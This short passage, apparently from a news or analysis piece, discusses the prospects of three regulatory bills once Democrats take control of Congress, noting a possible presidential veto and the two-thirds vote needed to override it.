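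Democrats will take control of Congress in January, according to Hashim and colleagues, which improves the chances of hearings and votes. But President Trump could veto any of these bills, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The current versions of the three regulatory bills have one Republican sponsor among them.
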